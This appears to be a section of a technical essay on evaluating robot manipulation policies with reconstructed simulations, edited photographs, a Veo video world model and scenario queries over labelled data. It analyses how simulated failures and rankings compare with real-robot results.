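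### Starting from a video of a real table

One way to keep scenes realistic is to copy real ones. *SimFoundry* starts from a single video of a table. Gemini 3 Pro lists the objects, a segmentation model cuts them out of one frame one at a time, and an image model fills the hole each one leaves. Other models turn the cut-outs into 3D meshes and work out their positions. Gemini also estimates each object's mass and friction, and the objects then settle in a physics simulator. This takes about five minutes per object, and for the robot experiments a person spent a few more minutes adjusting each scene.

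The system then makes variants, which its developers call digital cousins. For our mug, Gemini would list the parts, such as the handle and body, and suggest changes to their shape, structure or surface. An image model draws each changed mug, and Gemini checks whether it is reasonable, both in the real world and on this table, before the system builds the mesh. To vary layouts, the system picks new relations between objects, such as "left of", "behind" or "inside", from a list the user supplies.

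The prompts apply the realists' view very literally. They tell the model to reject unusual objects, and give a green banana as a good variation and a red banana as a bad one, on the grounds that people rarely see red bananas in daily life. But red bananas are a real variety sold in many countries. A filter like this enforces one idea of daily life, so a robot in a kitchen that doesn't fit that idea will meet objects that nobody tested.

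To see whether simulated results match real ones, the developers ran policies on seven tasks, in reality and in copies of the same scenes. Five policies attempted four easier tasks without further training. Three policies attempted three harder tasks after fine-tuning on 50 real demonstrations of each. The comparison uses two measures. Pearson's r shows how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which comes from Li and colleagues' work on SimplerEnv, measures errors in the ranking:

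MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wrong(i, j).

Here Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and wrong(i, j) is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If two policies succeed in 90% and 80% of real rollouts and the simulator swaps them, MMRV is 0.10. SimFoundry averaged a Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 over the seven tasks, close to the ideal values of 1 and 0.

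PolaRiS, an earlier system that also rebuilds real scenes for testing, matched the same policies' real results much less closely than SimFoundry did. Its average correlation works out at 0.31 over the six tasks where it can be calculated, and its average MMRV at 0.23. π0.5 put a marker in a cup in 92% of attempts in reality, 88% in SimFoundry and 4% in PolaRiS. On another task, GR00T N1.6 had the lowest success rate of the five policies in reality and the highest in PolaRiS.

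The comparison is somewhat unfair to PolaRiS, though, because it leaves out a step that PolaRiS usually includes, a little fine-tuning on its own simulated data to adapt the policy to its images. SimFoundry had a good reason to omit this step, since a fine-tuned policy is not quite the one that will be deployed.

SimFoundry's copies may also be worse in clutter. Hollis and colleagues, who built the competing system SceneAgent, tested both on a bin holding 20 objects. They scored each reconstruction by F1 at 1 cm, which is high only if most of the rebuilt surface lies within 1 cm of the true surface and most of the true surface lies within 1 cm of the rebuilt one. SimFoundry scored 6.9%, and SceneAgent's best configuration scored 60.75%. SimFoundry reports 81% to 92% on 12 scenes of its own. One bin isn't much evidence, but testers would especially want accurate copies of cluttered scenes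 such as full bins and crowded draining boards.

### A correct ranking can hide false failures

SimFoundry's detailed results show that a particular simulated failure may not occur on the real robot, even when simulated and real results are highly correlated. The starting positions were the same in both settings, so if a policy fails in 80% of simulated rollouts and 40% of real ones, at least half of the simulated failures didn't happen in the matching real rollouts. The last column of the table applies this calculation to some of the results.

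| Task | Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Simulated failures without a real counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Dishware | π0 | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Stack Dishware | π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| Store Marker | π0.5 | 60% | 20% | at least 50% |
| Throw Away Trash | π0.5 | 48% | 4% | at least 46% |
| Cup in Bowl | π0 | 88% | 56% | at least 73% |
| Marker in Cup | π0 | 40% | 40% | possibly none |

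On Stack Dishware, MMRV is 0 and the correlation is 0.883. Yet every simulated failure of π0 and π0.5 was false, because neither policy failed on the real robot. Collecting demonstrations to fix those failures would have addressed problems in the simulator, not in the policies. At least 42% of the simulated failures across the nine policy-task pairs in the harder group had no real counterpart, compared with at least 10% across the 20 pairs in the easier group. The developers suggest that small reconstruction errors push fine-tuned policies into situations they haven't seen, especially on long tasks.

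This can happen even with a perfect ranking. Suppose the simulated mugs are too slippery, so that half of all grasps that would work in reality fail. Three policies with real success rates of 90%, 80% and 60% then score 45%, 40% and 30%. The order is right, Pearson's r is 1 and MMRV is 0. But the best policy fails in 55% of simulated rollouts instead of 10%, so the slippery mugs cause 82% of its failures.

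The evidence that RoboLab agrees with reality is weaker still. Yang and colleagues compared four policies' success rates on the 120 handmade tasks with their RoboArena ratings, which come from paired tests on real robots. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order, was 1.00, and the Pearson correlation was 0.68. They reasonably prefer the Spearman figure, because RoboArena's Elo ratings aren't success rates and needn't be linearly related to them. But four policies can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a simulator that ranked them at random would match RoboArena's order about 4% of the time. With four points, a Pearson correlation at least as strong as 0.68, in either direction, would also appear by chance about a third of the time.

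The top policies were also easy to tell apart. π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of rollouts, π0-FAST in 15.5%, π0 in 5.0% and PaliGemma in 3.4%. π0.5 would probably come first in most sensible tests, even those with many false failures. Yang and colleagues leave the comparison of individual tasks to future work, but a tester would need that comparison before acting on any one failure.

Rankings are still useful for a developer choosing which of two versions to release. They just don't help much with deciding what to fix.

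### Editing photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoid simulated physics altogether. They take photographs from the start of real rollouts, edit them, and predict how well the policy would do without moving a robot. If we wanted to know what happens when a large bin stands beside our table, the method would work like this:

1. A person decides on the change and writes an instruction for the image editor.
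2. Imagen 3, Google's image model, makes four edited versions of each photograph. Gemini 1.5 Pro compares them with the original and picks the best, or rejects all four. This leaves 100 edited photographs.
3. The policy processes each photograph, and a program reads off its internal representation, which is a long list of numbers. The photograph's anomaly score is its average distance from the few most similar training photographs, measured between these lists.
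4. The program sets a threshold using ordinary photographs that the policy didn't train on. If the policy normally fails 35% of the time, the threshold is the score that about 35% of these photographs exceed.
5. The predicted success rate is the share of edited photographs below the threshold. If 60 of the 100 exceed it, the prediction is 40%.

The generative models supply the realistic pictures and check them, but people chose all 12 changes: three colours of light, three colours of table background, four added objects, a person standing near the table, and a different table height. Majumdar and colleagues tried each change on a real robot arm with two grasping policies, for more than 500 trials in total. As the method predicted, changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference.

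For the two policies, the Spearman correlation between the predicted and real order of the 12 changes was 0.8 and 0.7. The predicted success rates were off by 0.10 and 0.19 on average. Majumdar and colleagues say these errors are roughly what one would expect from measuring each real success rate with about 20 trials. That is about right for the first policy but understates the second policy's error, since chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 0.09 with 20 trials.

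Better editing might not remove the remaining error. When the same anomaly score was applied to real photographs of the changed scenes, the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, no better than with edited ones. There were only about 20 real photographs per change instead of 100, which adds noise, but the more likely cause is the assumption that a policy fails wherever a scene looks unfamiliar to it. An odd tablecloth may be unfamiliar but harmless, and a mug filled with sand can cause a failure even though it looks exactly like an empty one.

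The same paper has some of the best evidence that strange scenes reveal weaknesses that also matter in ordinary ones. The method predicted the largest drops for blue light, a blue table background and the changed table height. The team recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of these conditions and fine-tuned one policy on them together with the old data. Success rose to between two and seven times its former level in those conditions, and to between two and five times under colours of light and background for which the team had recorded no demonstrations. It also improved in ordinary conditions. Training under blue light, though few kitchens have it, evidently helped the policy cope with other changes of colour.

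The comparison is between the policy before and after fine-tuning, so any extra demonstrations might have produced part of the gain. Testing this would require fine-tuning a second copy of the original policy on 300 additional ordinary demonstrations and comparing the two fine-tuned policies.

### Hazards in a video model

A photograph of a hand beside a red block can't show whether the robot will touch the hand. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) replace the physics simulator with a video model in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They fine-tuned Veo 2, Google's video generator, on robot recordings to predict what four cameras would see if the robot made a given series of movements. The policy chooses its next movements from the generated images, the video model generates the result, and this repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge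 whether the robot succeeded.

This is attractive for scenes with liquids, cloth or people, which are hard to simulate with physics code. Gemini's image editor alters the overhead photograph according to a written description, and another version of Veo generates matching views for the other three cameras. The team checked the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot, using eight versions of one policy and five tasks.

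The video model ranked the eight versions accurately in ordinary scenes, though it predicted lower success rates than the real ones. For the version that did best in those scenes, the model also predicted the effects of four changes: a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and a new object to pick up. It predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the new object most. Real trials agreed, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86, though the correlation rests on only a handful of points. The videos also showed why new objects caused trouble. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy went for a more familiar object, a banana.

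For hazards, the team generated pairs of a scene and a request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded those that didn't meet three criteria. The scene had to contain something dangerous, such as a knife or a full glass. The danger had to be clear only from the picture and the request together. And either something had to be ambiguous, such as which bottle "the bottle" refers to, or a person had to be within reach. These criteria make sense for testing a policy, because a simple filter on instructions could already block a request to pour bleach over a laptop.

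In one simulated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still inside. When the team recreated both scenes with real props, the robot behaved the same way. This is good evidence that the method can find dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk.

The paper doesn't report how many hazard scenes the policy handled safely, or how many accidents in the videos didn't happen on the real robot. Without the second figure, a tester who sees ten generated accidents can't tell whether to expect ten real ones or two. The model also makes mistakes. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else, and the model generally simulates contact with small objects poorly. A video may correctly show a glass being knocked over but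 show it landing in the wrong place.

### Looking for the scene in real recordings

A tester can look for an existing recording of a scene like the simulated one instead of setting the scene up. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to do this for self-driving cars. The tester describes the failure scene as a Scenic program, and an algorithm finds every real image whose scene the program could have generated. The tester then runs the car's vision system on those images to see whether it still fails.

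The algorithm never looks at the images themselves. It reads their labels, which list each object's type, position and direction. For our earlier Scenic program with the mug, plate and jar, it would go through a labelled photograph like this:

1. It matches the mug, plate and jar in the program to labelled objects. Extra objects on the table don't matter.
2. It checks whether the program could have put the mug at its labelled position. If so, it treats that position as fixed.
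3. It checks the plate in the same way, given where the mug is, and then the jar.
4. It checks the requirements, for example that the jar is within 10 cm of the mug.

Each check is a set of equations and inequalities, and software called an SMT solver determines whether they have a solution. The checks require a solver because a program can contain random choices that no label records. For example, if a program places two cars relative to the same random spot on the kerb, the solver has to find one spot consistent with both cars' positions.

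Programs written to generate scenes are often too exact for searching photographs. Our program puts the plate level with the mug, so it wouldn't match a photograph in which the plate is 1 cm further back. The tester first has to allow some variation in position. Kim and colleagues' programs, for example, let a car sit up to a metre to either side of its expected line.

The algorithm searched 700 images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, for five traffic scenes, and three people searched the same images by eye. The algorithm returned every image that all three people had picked. For pedestrians in an intersection, it returned 58 images, and the people agreed on 42. Of the other 16, the people had missed eight, and eight were false matches caused by wrong labels, such as a pedestrian on the pavement who was labelled as being in the road. Each search took the algorithm 7 to 40 minutes,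 and the time grows exponentially with the number of objects because it tries every way of matching them. The people needed about an hour for all five scenes.

The search can also help estimate how often a scene occurs. It found two images of a car driving against the traffic with another vehicle nearby. If the 700 images were a fair sample of driving, that situation would make up somewhere between 0.1% and 1% of it, but they weren't quite a fair sample because the team had removed images with more than four objects. Neither the algorithm nor the people found a match for a car cutting in from the next lane, which drivers see all the time, so an empty result from a few hundred images doesn't show that a scene is unrealistic.

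The method can only partly check simulated failures. Kim and colleagues tested how well the search works, but not whether any simulated failure recurred on the images it found. The method also covers only single moments, which suits pedestrian detection better than grasping. For our robot, a person or a vision model would first have to label the objects in thousands of recorded kitchen scenes. The tester could then give the policy the matching pictures and compare its first movements with the human operator's. This would catch a robot that reaches for a picture of a mug on a cereal box, but not one that lets a real mug slip.

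### Failures that belong to the simulator

Physics simulators tend to be inaccurate in contact, friction and rendering. Yang and colleagues list contact and friction among RoboLab's limitations and acknowledge that its images still differ from real ones. A tester can often work out which of these inaccuracies caused a simulated failure.

The first step is to run the policy on an unchanged copy of a scene it handles well in reality. If it fails there, as π0 did when stacking dishes, variations of that scene will probably contain the same false failures, so there is no point in generating them yet. The next step is to replay the commands from a successful real rollout in the copy, without the policy or its cameras, as Li and colleagues did. If the replay succeeds, the physics is probably good enough and the problem is more likely to be in the images. If it fails, the problem is more likely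 to be in the simulated contact or friction. Small errors in an object's position can also spoil a replay, so it is worth trying several recordings.

Some faults have fairly clear symptoms:

| What happens in the rollout | Likely fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The mug slides out of a firm grip | Friction is too low | Measure the real mug's friction and rerun with that value |
| The mug trembles or jumps when touched | The contact calculation is unstable | Halve the simulator's time step and rerun |
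| The gripper can't enter a wide handle | The collision shape has filled in the gap | Display the collision shape |
| The arm wanders and touches nothing | The images look wrong to the policy | Compare its behaviour on a photograph and a rendering of the same scene |

The last symptom is the least reliable, because policies on real robots also wander when they fail to interpret a scene. Majumdar and colleagues' anomaly score could help here. If a rendering of an ordinary table scores as much more anomalous than a photograph of the same table, failures in that rendered scene are suspect.

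Friction values are especially suspect when a language model has supplied them. SimFoundry has Gemini guess them, and a picture of a mug doesn't show how slippery its glaze is. A tester can rerun the failing scene with several friction values across the plausible range. If the policy fails at all of them, the failure doesn't depend on the guess. If it fails only at the lowest, somebody should measure the friction of a few real mugs before recording any demonstrations.

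Splitting a task into steps can also show where the simulation goes wrong. In Store Marker, the robot has to open a drawer before it can put the marker in. π0.5 completed the task in 20% of simulated rollouts and 60% of real ones. When the simulation started with the drawer already open, it succeeded in 76%. So most of its simulated failures involved the drawer, whose joint friction is another rough estimate from Gemini. SimFoundry presents this test mainly as a way to improve the correlation between simulated and real results, which rose from 0.90 to 0.95 over the three harder tasks. But the new figure compares a shortened simulated task with the full real one, so some of the improvement comes from skipping the step that the simulator seems to get wrong.

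The tester still has to try some of the failures on a real robot. Running ten rollouts in each of 20 randomly chosen failing scenes takes 200 real rollouts. If the policy also does badly in 12 of the 20 scenes, about 60% of the simulated failures carry over to the real robot, with a 95% interval of 39% to 78%. The sample should be random because the failures with the most convincing videos are probably also the most likely to recur, so choosing those would inflate the estimate. The tester should use a dummy hand in scenes with people and cold coffee in scenes with hot drinks.
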